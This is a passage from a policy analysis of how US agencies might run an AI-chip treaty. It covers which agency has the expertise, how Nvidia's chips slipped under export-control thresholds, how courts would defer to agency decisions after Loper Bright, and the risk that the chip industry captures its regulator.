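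The Defense Department has had good reason to study suspicious hardware. A 2012 Senate investigation found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in the military supply chain, involving more than a million parts. Its Defense Microelectronics Activity accredits trusted chip suppliers and can make replacements for discontinued parts. Much of this work is on older components for weapons, so its engineers would need time to learn about AI servers.

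The most useful part of the NRC's experience is its procedures. By the end of 2020, the NRC had contributed several hundred entries to the American nuclear declarations. Its specialists know how to compare a company's books with a physical count and investigate any difference. Chips are easier to count than nuclear material because they are separate items with serial numbers, whereas nuclear material can never be weighed exactly and some of it sticks inside pipes.

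The Energy Department has by far the strongest record of running large clusters. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's El Capitan supercomputer has 44,544 AMD processors, each about as fast as an H100. It is nearly 11 times the size of the hall in Ohio. Livermore has about 9,000 employees, but only a fraction of them work on its computers. Those staff know how to supply power and cooling and keep secret work separate, but they mostly serve scientists and weapons designers rather than commercial customers.

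Monitors would also have to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. CAISI's staff understand both activities, but they test finished models and don't monitor data centres. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has roughly 3,000 employees and is expert in measurement, so it could help design a reliable way to tell the two activities apart.

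Destroying chips may need the most new work. The National Security Agency, which is part of Defense, requires that machines for destroying solid-state storage leave pieces no larger than 2 millimetres, a standard meant to make data unreadable. Breaking an H100's processor is easy, but the memory and circuit board around it might still be usable. The draft agreement bans unauthorised salvage, so a technician would also have to account for those parts, and tell a dead processor from a working one on a broken board.

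### How Nvidia met the 2022 limits

BIS's first controls on AI chips, issued in October 2022, are a good test of how well it writes technical rules. According to SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*, a chip needed a licence for China under these controls only if it both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score, an early version of TPP, of at least 4,800.

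| Chip | Link speed, GB a second | TPP | Controlled in 2022? | Controlled in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | 15,824 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 15,824 | No | Yes |

Nvidia made the A800 by slowing the A100's links and leaving its processing speed unchanged. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* (2023) describes the slower link as the only difference between the two chips. Nvidia was open about the change. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit.

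BIS had a sensible reason to limit link speed. Developers spread a large model over many chips, which have to wait for each other's results if the links are slow. But good software can reduce the waiting, and SemiAnalysis judged that the modified chips performed almost identically to the originals in AI work. Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of the modified chips to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train the model it built R1 on. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times what their agreement would allow.

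The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) admitted some of this a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It said it had learned of other chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, and agreed that its instructions for calculating a chip's performance had not been clear enough for everyone to get the same answer. One commenter on the 2022 rule said BIS had not seemed ready to advise the public on it.

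In its defence, the bureau said it had to act quickly because a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. This is reasonable, and a chip treaty would create the same pressure to act quickly. However, BIS made the mistake even though it had consulted its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, before issuing the 2022 rule.

### The 2023 revision and the rules in 2026

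The 2023 revision removed the link-speed test and kept the TPP limit of 4,800. It also added a test based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now also needed a full licence if its density was 5.92 or more. This stopped buyers from replacing one large restricted chip with several small, efficient ones. BIS created a lighter procedure for less powerful data-centre chips and the fastest gaming chips. CSET explains that makers also can't escape the limits by splitting a processor into several parts on one circuit board, because BIS adds the parts together.

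The new rule covered the A800 and H800, but Nvidia soon designed another chip, the H20, to stay below its thresholds. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The lighter controls began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP above 1,600, so the H20 fell just below both thresholds. It has more memory than an H100, which makes it good at inference (running trained models). IFP's *The H20 Problem* points out that officials set the controls before inference became important to developing advanced AI. The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025.

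BIS fixed the problem it had found, but its revised rule still missed the H20, which turned out to be important. Scher and colleagues' draft would do better here because it would cover a cluster that exceeds either the speed limit or the memory limit. Fourteen connected H20s would be enough to qualify.

The draft still has a weakness like the one in the 2022 rule, because it covers a set of chips only if the set is both large and connected. An owner could put servers in two buildings and keep the link between them just below 25 gigabits a second. The draft would still cover the chips if they worked on tasks together, but the agency would have to know what they were computing to prove it. The officials writing the American rules would need advice from network engineers as well as chip specialists.

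By 2026 BIS was measuring whole data centres as well as single chips. Its November rule requires suppliers to get a licence if they know their chips are going to an overseas data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to a total TPP of more than 12 million, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 758 H100-equivalents, and the Ohio hall has more than five times as much. The limit also applies to linked data centres that share work, so BIS will have to answer some of the questions a treaty would raise about connected clusters. The same rule rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had already said it would not enforce. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide.

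BIS took much longer to deal with rented computing than with the A800. Its 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but left unclear whether this included renting out the chips' computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now claims the ban covered such rentals all along. The delay is weaker evidence of BIS's technical skill than the A800 case, because officials also disagreed about policy and the bureau's legal powers.

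BIS has loosened other rules. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would deny licences for some advanced chips bound for China and began judging applications case by case, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists what exporters must provide, including evidence of the total TPP they plan to ship and data showing that the exports will not delay American orders. Even under the looser policy, BIS needs engineers to check these figures.

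### Departures and new posts

BIS has been losing licensing staff. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff* reports that the average licence review took 76 days in the first half of 2025, twice as long as in 2023. More complicated applications caused some of the delay, so the departures don't explain all of it. Losing experienced staff would especially harm a chip programme if those who left included the people who had learned from the A800 and H20.

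Some of those who remain may have less influence. Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove blames "baseless distrust and marginalization of career staff" for much of BIS's trouble in her office's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026). She is a Democrat criticising a Republican administration, but the November rule gives her view some support. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the BIS announcement quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS's engineers may therefore have had little chance to improve it.

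The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has asked Congress for more specialists. Its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requests $6 million for 19 posts, including specialised engineers. The 2027 request includes 38 engineers to serve as expert witnesses, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, which criticises BIS for saying nothing about building up its licensing and guidance. Torres Trade Law reports that BIS also wants engineers and technical experts for the unit that handles licensing. Even if Congress funds all these posts, engineers can't check servers while they are preparing for trials.

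### Finding enough experts

Which agency has the most expertise depends on the task. BIS knows the most about writing chip limits, and Energy knows the most about running the machines. Congress has reason to put BIS in charge because the lead agency would have to decide every day what the rules covered, but could pay a commercial operator to run a data centre. BIS's record is mixed, but it has already made and corrected mistakes that a new agency might repeat.

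The lead agency could borrow experts from the other agencies. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, staff at Energy's laboratories can work for a federal agency for up to two years, which may be extended by another two. For the Ohio hall, BIS could send a licensing engineer to identify the chips, a Livermore specialist to trace the network and a Defense tester to examine suspicious boards. Many of the borrowed staff would already have security clearances, which often take longer to obtain than the 120 days in the draft agreement.

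Lending staff between agencies works only if the agencies can also share information. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) reports that licence data are spread across several classified and unclassified systems, and that few Defense and Energy staff can use one of BIS's classified sites. Khan finds a similar problem at CAISI, which lacks workable arrangements for receiving classified information from other agencies. The agencies would need to fix these problems before a treaty took effect, or borrowed experts could spend much of their first month waiting for access.

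Special pay would help the government hire people with skills it lacks. OpenAI wants CAISI to have hiring powers like those of CHIPS for America, the Commerce programme that subsidises chip factories. Khan thinks these powers would speed up hiring but wouldn't close the gap between government and industry pay. A House draft implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, and she expects that with that budget, a shortage of experts would constrain CAISI more than a shortage of computing power.

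The cost would still be small compared with the value of the chips. Fifty engineers at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, about a fifth of the price of the chips in the Ohio hall. Congress would have to allow salaries far above the normal federal limit of just under $200,000, and the hiring agency would need conflict-of-interest rules for recruits from chip companies.

High pay might not be enough to attract engineers if the jobs seem insecure. A July 2026 letter to BIS, posted on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website, cites a GAO report on how executive actions changed the rules for probationary employees and reduced staff at several agencies. Federal employees are usually easier to dismiss during probation, so an engineer might hesitate to leave a secure job for one they could lose within a year. Fixed contracts of two or three years would reduce that risk and cover the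 period when the agency had the most chips to identify.

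## How courts would treat each agency's decisions

Some owners would challenge the engineers' findings in court. Deference is the weight a judge gives to an agency's view, and it depends mainly on what the judge has to decide. The company in Ohio could raise four kinds of question:

| Question | Example | Usual weight of the agency's view |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the statute | Are two networks in one hall a single cluster? | Persuasive at most, unless Congress delegated the question |
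| Meaning of the treaty | Is a rented hall a sensitive facility? | Heavy, but not binding |
| Technical findings | Can chips with slow links train a large model together? | Heavy, if the agency explains itself |
| National security | Would a visit to the defence machines expose secrets? | Heavy, within limits |

### The meaning of the statute

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 U.S. Supreme Court case, a judge who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the judge would have read the statute differently. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

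A chip agency could easily face suits like those that herring boat owners brought against the Commerce Department, which had made them pay up to $710 a day for observers who monitored their catch. The fisheries statute named three groups that had to pay for observers, and the herring fleet was not one of them. Two appeals courts upheld the rule under Chevron. The Supreme Court told them to decide again without Chevron, because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the main law on challenges to agencies, leaves questions of law to judges. If a chip statute provided for inspectors but did not say who paid them, chip owners who were billed could bring a similar suit.

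Agencies can still influence the meaning of a statute in two ways. The first is express delegation, where Congress assigns a question to an agency, for example by telling it to define a term. The judge then checks that the delegation is constitutional, and that the agency stayed within it and gave good reasons. One of the Supreme Court's examples is a law that lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission define a "substantial safety hazard".

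Without a delegation, an agency can still try to persuade the judge. Under Skidmore v. Swift & Co. (1944), courts weigh an agency's view by how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. SCOTUSblog reports that nearly every federal appeals court has relied on Skidmore since 2024, but that judges on the Sixth and Eleventh Circuits have disagreed about whether it survives.

Courts' emphasis on consistency is awkward for BIS, which has repeatedly changed its chip rules and now claims that its 2023 rule always covered rented computing. Under a new statute, BIS would have a better chance of persuading them if it published its interpretation of the law soon after passage and kept to it.

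Agencies can also win without deference. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation describes a case in which the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, first accepted an energy regulator's reading of a statute as reasonable under Chevron. After Loper Bright, the court reconsidered the case, and in September 2025 it accepted the same reading as the best one.

Congress could reduce the uncertainty by reusing words that courts have already interpreted, such as those in the Atomic Energy Act. The Supreme Court left earlier rulings in place even where judges had relied on Chevron. However, *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026), whose co-author Mulvey was lead counsel for the herring companies, lists the treatment of such precedents as an unresolved question.

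### Several agencies, one statute

Even before 2024, judges often refused to defer when several agencies administered the same law. The D.C. Circuit explained why in *Collins v. National Transportation Safety Board* (2003), a dispute that also involved a treaty. After two ships collided in Miami's harbour channel, the Coast Guard suspended one pilot's licence because he had not given five blasts on the whistle. An international rule requires this signal when a pilot is "in doubt" about another ship's actions. The National Transportation Safety Board reversed the suspension because the pilot had been certain that the other ship was doing the wrong thing, and so was not in doubt.

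The court sided with the Coast Guard, the main enforcer. But the Navy and the states enforced the same rule against other pilots, so the judges also had to consider how shared enforcement affected deference. They distinguished three kinds of statute:

- **Laws that apply across the government**, such as the Freedom of Information Act. No agency has special expertise in them, so the judge decides alone.
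- **Laws under which several expert agencies can regulate the same company**, such as the banking law that four regulators enforced. The company could face conflicting orders, so the judge may also need to decide alone.
- **Laws that give each agency its own set of people to regulate.** Nobody faces two regulators, so deference was still possible.

Dividing chip sites among agencies, as in the nuclear model, looks like the third kind. But if Commerce and Defense both claim part of the hall in Ohio, it looks more like the banking law. A single lead agency or a compute authority would avoid most of this problem. The chemical weapons model partly avoids it, because State approves the rules that Commerce publishes.

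Much of this reasoning lost its importance when Chevron ended, since no agency's reading of an ambiguous law now binds a judge. It still affects how persuasive a judge finds an agency's reading. The D.C. Circuit warned that if the three enforcers read the rule differently, the "power to persuade" of each reading would fall sharply. Suppose Commerce had written to the Ohio company that a defence contract did not exempt its chips, and Defense had written the opposite. The Justice Department would probably present one position in court, but the company's lawyer would show the judge both letters.

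Weaver (2014) asked whether courts should defer differently when Congress wanted several agencies to administer a statute and they wrote one rule together. Courts never needed to settle that question under Chevron, but a joint rule could still help by giving a judge evidence that the agencies had agreed before anyone sued.

### What the treaty means, and who should say so

Courts have deferred more to the executive branch on treaties. In Kolovrat v. Oregon (1961), the Supreme Court said that judges interpret treaties for themselves but give great weight to the interpretations of the departments that negotiate and enforce them. It repeated this principle in Sumitomo v. Avagliano (1982), where the American and Japanese governments agreed on what their treaty meant, and again in Medellín v. Texas (2008).

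The formula has never guaranteed that the government wins. In Hamdan v. Rumsfeld (2006), the Court rejected the government's reading of the Geneva Conventions. In GE Energy v. Outokumpu (2020), an arbitration case, the Court admitted that it had never fully explained why the executive's view of a treaty deserves weight, and it declined to decide how much weight to give that view. Loper Bright concerned statutes, so it did not settle the question either.

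State can better claim to know what the negotiators meant, because its officials attended the negotiations and kept the records. But the formula also covers enforcement, which would favour Commerce if BIS ran the inspections. Jinks and Katyal (2007), who argue against broad deference on foreign relations law, treat bureaucratic expertise as a precondition for deference. On that view, a judge should listen to State about a promise to China and to BIS about how a network works. If the two departments disagreed about the treaty's text, courts would probably give State's reading only a little more weight.

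A treaty might not bind a private owner without a statute. In Medellín, the Supreme Court held that American courts did not have to enforce a judgment by the International Court of Justice in favour of Mexican prisoners in the United States, although the country had agreed to comply. It also held that the President could not make the judgment binding on the states by himself. If the chip treaty's members lowered the threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, American owners would therefore probably have no new duty until Congress, or an agency with delegated power, changed the domestic rule.

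A treaty can still affect how a judge reads a statute. Under a principle from an 1804 case about a ship called the Charming Betsy, judges try to avoid reading an ambiguous statute in a way that conflicts with international law. *The Charming Betsy Canon* (2025) cites cases that applied the principle to treaties. The principle would help any agency whose rules followed the chip treaty closely, and hurt one that wrote generous exemptions.

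Bond v. United States (2014) is a warning against relying too much on a treaty. Carol Anne Bond put irritating chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon under the 1998 chemical weapons act, whose wording covers almost any harmful use of a toxic chemical.

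All nine justices voted to overturn the conviction. Six read the act narrowly, because the prosecutors' reading would have turned many ordinary local crimes into federal ones and Congress had not clearly asked for that. The other three thought the act covered what Bond had done but that Congress had no power to punish it.

A chip statute could raise a similar problem. By BIS's measure, 48 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards slightly exceed 16 H100-equivalents. If the treaty's annex counted them as AI chips, a large gaming café could be a covered cluster. If a prosecutor charged the café's owner with hiding a cluster, a court might narrow the statute for everyone, including the owners the treaty was meant to catch. Congress could reduce this risk by stating whether the law covers gaming equipment.

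### Technical findings

Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1983) contains one of the strongest statements of judicial deference to experts. When the NRC assessed the environmental effects of new reactors, it assumed that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful, though it acknowledged that this was uncertain. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption and said that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its special expertise.

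The Court took a similar approach in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025), a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah. A lower court had faulted the environmental review for not adequately analyzing the oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It said that judges decide for themselves what a statute means, but should give substantial deference to an agency's factual and practical judgements if they are reasonable and the agency explains them.

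If BIS found that the chips in two buildings could train a model together, a judge would probably accept the finding. Energy could expect the same respect for a finding about power and cooling, and so could a compute authority with experienced engineers. State would have a harder time defending a technical finding made without consulting any of them. This is a good reason to record which experts made a decision, particularly if the lead agency borrowed them.

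A rushed rule would be more vulnerable in court. In Ohio v. EPA (2024), the Supreme Court blocked an air pollution plan by five votes to four because the agency had probably failed to answer an important objection. BIS could make the same mistake if it wrote its chip rules in a few weeks, and an owner's lawyer would surely cite BIS's unclear 2022 instructions.

### Does a security agency win more often?

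Congress might hope that Defense or Energy would do better in court than Commerce because judges are cautious about reviewing national security decisions. The case usually cited for this is Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988). The Navy refused a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, and then dismissed him. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for refusing the clearance.

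Egan would support Defense's authority to decide who may enter the part of the Ohio hall that does its work. It would give much less support to the claim that a statute exempts 2,048 chips, because that is a question of law. The Court also said that Congress can provide for review. In Webster v. Doe, decided the same year, it let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims.

Cases about property and business interests give little support to the idea that a security agency automatically wins:

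| Case | Who acted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952) | President Truman told the Commerce Secretary to seize steel mills during the Korean War | Government lost, because no statute allowed it |
| Ralls v. CFIUS (2014) | President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a Navy site | Company won the right to see and answer the unclassified evidence |
| Xiaomi v. Department of Defense (2021) | Defense listed a phone maker as a Chinese military company | A judge suspended the listing because the evidence was too weak |
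| Changji Esquel v. Raimondo (2022) | Commerce restricted exports to a Chinese textile company | Government won at an early stage |
| DJI v. Department of Defense (2025) | Defense listed a drone maker as a Chinese military company | Government won, though the judge rejected some of its reasons |

Changji Esquel, which Commerce won, is the most useful case for chips. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company challenging one has to show a much more obvious abuse of power. That protection comes from the statute, so it would not cover a new BIS programme for chips inside the country. Congress could write a similar exemption for any lead agency, but chip owners could still bring constitutional claims, including claims for compensation.

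The end of Chevron deference may have changed less here than elsewhere. Just Security expected only "ripples" in foreign relations and national security cases, because judges already had other reasons to respect the executive's views. But those reasons can also apply to Commerce when it decides a security question. Choosing Defense to win lawsuits would therefore be a mistake, and a clear statute and good evidence would help more.

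### Emergency powers after the tariff case

If Congress had not acted, a president might try to start consolidation under an existing emergency law, most likely the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The Act allows the President, after declaring an emergency about a threat that comes largely from abroad, to investigate, block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

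In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine justices held that this law does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had relied on the power to "regulate" imports, but the majority replied that taxing is different from regulating, that the law never mentions tariffs, and that no earlier president had used it to impose them.

The justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before they accept that a statute grants an extraordinary power. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues said that the doctrine has no exception for emergencies and that it applied to tariffs despite their effect on foreign affairs. Three other justices thought the doctrine was unnecessary in this case. The three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs, and Justice Kavanaugh argued for a foreign affairs exception.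 *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) calls the decision fractured and the doctrine's future far from settled.

The ruling doesn't directly cover an order about chips, because tariffs involve Congress's power to tax. The 1977 law also names holding, using and transporting property. But the law covers only property with a foreign interest, so it would be a weak basis for moving chips owned entirely by an American company. It might cover a cluster in Ohio with a Chinese part-owner. Even then, blocking a sale would be easier to justify than destroying the hardware.

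Consolidation would probably count as a major question. Taking a million H100s would involve about $31 billion of property, and one of the cases Roberts cited as a comparison, about an eviction ban, involved nearly $50 billion. Any agency would be safer with a statute that explicitly let it order, move, take and destroy chips than with one that only directed it to "regulate" them.

### Fines and juries

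Fines raise a separate problem, because the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for securities fraud through its own hearings. The Court reasoned that such fines punish wrongdoing and that securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud, which juries decided.

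The Court limited the effect of that ruling in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Federal Communications Commission had fined four phone companies between $12 million and $80 million over their customers' location data. The Court upheld the procedure, eight to one, because the orders did not bind anyone. A company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department wins a new trial, with a jury if the company wants one. Until then, the commission can't charge interest or hold the unpaid fine against the company.

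A chip statute could copy this design, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Energy Department already uses a similar one for some penalties. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* points out that the Court relied partly on the communications law's explicit right to a jury, so a chip statute should state that right too. Commerce itself runs most penalty proceedings under the chemical weapons act. If its fines became binding before a jury had heard the case, owners could challenge them more easily.

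Commerce might not need a jury for every fine. The Court recognises an exception for "public rights", which covers some foreign commerce, so fines for illegal exports may be safer from a jury-trial challenge than fines for hiding a cluster in the US. Fines for hiding a cluster might also qualify, because the common law imposed no duty to register chips and the Court has allowed agencies to decide some cases about entirely new duties. The exception's boundary is still unclear.

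A valid fine could still come too late. At the NRC's maximum daily rate, 120 days of obstruction would cost the Ohio company about $45 million, but it could refuse to pay and wait for a trial. The Justice Department has five years to sue over an FCC fine, and may choose not to. A compute authority with the power to go to court itself could sue even if the Justice Department would not, but it would still need a jury.

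Congress could let owners choose between a quick agency hearing and a jury trial. It should not let Defense require contractors to give up the jury to get a contract. The U.S. Code already forbids officials from demanding that kind of waiver for the chemical weapons programme. For the first 120 days, the agency would do better to ask a judge for an order that lets inspectors in or stops chips from leaving. Judges can issue such orders within days, normally without a jury.

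### Two ways to define a covered cluster

The wording of one definition could decide many of these cases. Congress might choose between these two clauses:

- **Named official:** "The Secretary of Commerce shall define 'covered cluster' by regulation, as necessary to carry out the treaty."
- **Silent:** "A 'covered cluster' is any set of connected AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents."

Suppose a university laboratory has 16 H100s in one building and 8 in another, with a link of 20 gigabits a second between them. The two groups of chips never work on the same task. Under the draft treaty they do not count as connected, because the link is below 25 gigabits a second. BIS then issues a rule that treats any link above 10 gigabits a second as a connection, which would put all 24 chips in one cluster, and the university sues.

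Under the silent clause, the judge must find the best meaning of "connected". In everyday English, any two computers joined by a network cable are connected, which could make half the country's servers one cluster. After Bond, a judge would probably look for a narrower meaning, and the treaty's limit of 25 gigabits is an obvious choice. State could tell the judge that the negotiators chose this number deliberately. BIS's engineers could explain why a limit of 10 gigabits would be safer, but that is an argument for changing the law, so the university would probably win.

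Under the clause that names the Secretary, the judge first has to confirm that Congress delegated the definition, which it plainly did. The judge then checks whether the rule is "necessary to carry out the treaty" and whether BIS has explained it. BIS would have a good chance of winning if it said that owners were setting their links just under 25 gigabits to escape the treaty, and showed that 24 chips with a slower link could still train a restricted model. It would probably lose if it had picked 10 without giving a reason, or had ignored the university's comments on the draft.

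The Secretary's power would still have limits. A rule that covered a single gaming computer would fail, because the treaty doesn't require it. A post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, argues that the Supreme Court's examples of express delegation are all narrow. The clause would be safer in court if Congress set the threshold and let the Secretary define only "connected" and "AI chip".

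But a fixed threshold would be harder to update. If the treaty's threshold fell to 8, the Secretary could issue a new rule under the first clause, but Congress would have to amend the silent clause. Barczewski (2024) suggests in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* that Congress may respond to the end of Chevron with more express delegations. For chips, Congress could let the Secretary lower the threshold only after the treaty body does so.

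Congress should also name only one official to define the term. If the clause required Commerce and Defense to define it jointly, there would be no definition until they agreed. If each department could write its own definition, a judge would first have to decide which one applied to the hall in Ohio.

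## The risk that industry steers its regulator

If Congress named one official to define a covered cluster, chip companies would know whom to lobby. Nvidia designs most of the chips, knows more about them than any agency does, and could gain or lose sales depending on how that official counts them. The risk is capture, in which an industry's influence steadily shifts regulation away from the public's interest and towards the industry's.

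### What counts as capture

The best-known statement of this idea is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and benefits most from it. A few companies that each stand to gain millions will organise to influence a rule, while millions of people who each lose a little will not. One of his examples was occupational licensing, which people already in a trade can use to keep newcomers out. Stigler later advised researchers to infer a law's true purpose from who gained and who lost.

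Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this standard is much too loose, because almost any rule leaves somebody better off. They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

- what the public interest is, in terms that a critic could prove wrong
- that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- that the industry intended this and did enough to plausibly cause an appreciable part of the change.

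The change must also be consistent or repeated, so one lenient decision is not enough. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases, but they consider false diagnoses much more common. They say the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which airlines could fly where, probably comes closest to meeting it, but even there they find the industry's part hard to prove.

The public interest is the hardest of the three to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers could derive it from the laws Congress has passed. That would work well for chip consolidation, because a statute could set a measurable goal, such as having every covered chip at its registered location.

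Companies can use regulation to keep competitors out, as Stigler expected, or they can weaken rules that cost them money, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Consolidation would encourage both. Chip makers would want a narrow definition of a covered cluster. Large cloud companies might prefer a broad one, because smaller owners would then have to move their chips into the large companies' buildings. An official could wrongly assume that the cloud companies supported the broad definition because it served the public.

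A regulator can rely on industry's knowledge without being captured. BIS has to ask Nvidia what a new chip can do, and Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, views such close relationships more favourably than most writers on the subject do. BIS consulted industry experts before it issued the 2022 rule that Nvidia met by slowing the A100's links. Haste and a poor guess about link speed would explain the mistake in that rule as well as capture would. An agency with its own engineers could check industry's advice before acting on it.

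If a president orders lenient rules because he thinks chip sales help the country, the agency that writes them is obeying its elected superior rather than industry. But a company may have persuaded the president, and Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture is broad enough to include influence on politicians.

### Splitting promotion from regulation

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote the civilian nuclear industry and regulate its safety. By the early 1970s critics thought that promoting the industry was weakening the commission's safety regulation. At hearings in 1972, some of the commission's own experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as well as its rules assumed. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

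The split gave the safety regulators their own leaders and budget, and they no longer had to promote reactors. But many of the same staff moved to the NRC, so not everyone's habits changed. John Kemeny's inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

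A later case at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio comes closer to passing the strict test. In late 2001 the NRC let the plant's owner postpone a safety inspection by about six weeks. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. The owner later agreed to pay $28 million after its employees gave the NRC false information. The case is good evidence that industry acted and that the public interest was harmed, but it concerns a single decision.

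The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, had a similar conflict over oil. It leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected about $13 billion a year from energy and mineral production, and inspected the companies' rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. A month later Interior's inspector general reported that staff at one Louisiana office had accepted gifts from companies. One inspector had checked four of a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company.

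Many people concluded that the industry had captured the agency. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, Christopher Carrigan puts more weight on politicians and voters, who wanted domestic oil and the money it raised. If he is right, the agency was often doing what elected leaders asked.

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar replaced the Minerals Management Service with three offices, one each for leasing, safety and revenue. Safety inspectors no longer worked for the officials who sold leases, but all three offices still answered to the Interior Secretary. The split also did not supply enough inspectors. In 2010 the Gulf had 55 for about 3,000 offshore facilities. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that the new safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

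A Senate-confirmed under secretary for clusters inside Commerce would resemble Salazar's reform, and a compute authority would resemble the 1974 split. The compute authority would go further, because neither its head nor its inspectors would be responsible for promoting the industry. Under either arrangement, a president could still ask the regulator to favour sales.

### Licences to sell to China

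The US government now has a direct financial interest in some chip sales, much as it had in offshore oil. When President Trump allowed Nvidia's H200 sales to China in December 2025, he said the United States would receive 25% of the money.

The decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Lau and colleagues. Commerce then approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble them into servers. A New York Times investigation found that some of these companies had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

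Under the strict test, the lobbying is evidence of industry action, and the new policy plainly suited Nvidia. A move away from the public interest is harder to prove, because the 2018 export law aims both to keep technology from strengthening foreign militaries and to preserve American leadership in technology. Defenders of the sales say that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Critics reply that chips are what Chinese developers lack. Even if the critics are right, the case is stronger evidence of Nvidia's influence at the White House than of the capture of BIS, because the President made the decision openly.

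Government may also influence the industry. In November 2026 Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Huang, and the board did so 11 days after he had resigned. Five Democratic senators want to know why the President intervened.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, bears more directly on BIS. In a joint statement with Commerce on 17 November, the Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 into whether the company had broken export controls. Investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

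The New York Times added allegations that the statement did not address. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* summarises the newspaper's report that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the investigators in August 2025 to ask about the case. He reportedly said Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had authorised the contact. The investigators declined to meet him, and some feared the contact could compromise their work. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to suspend its investigation and hand over the case.

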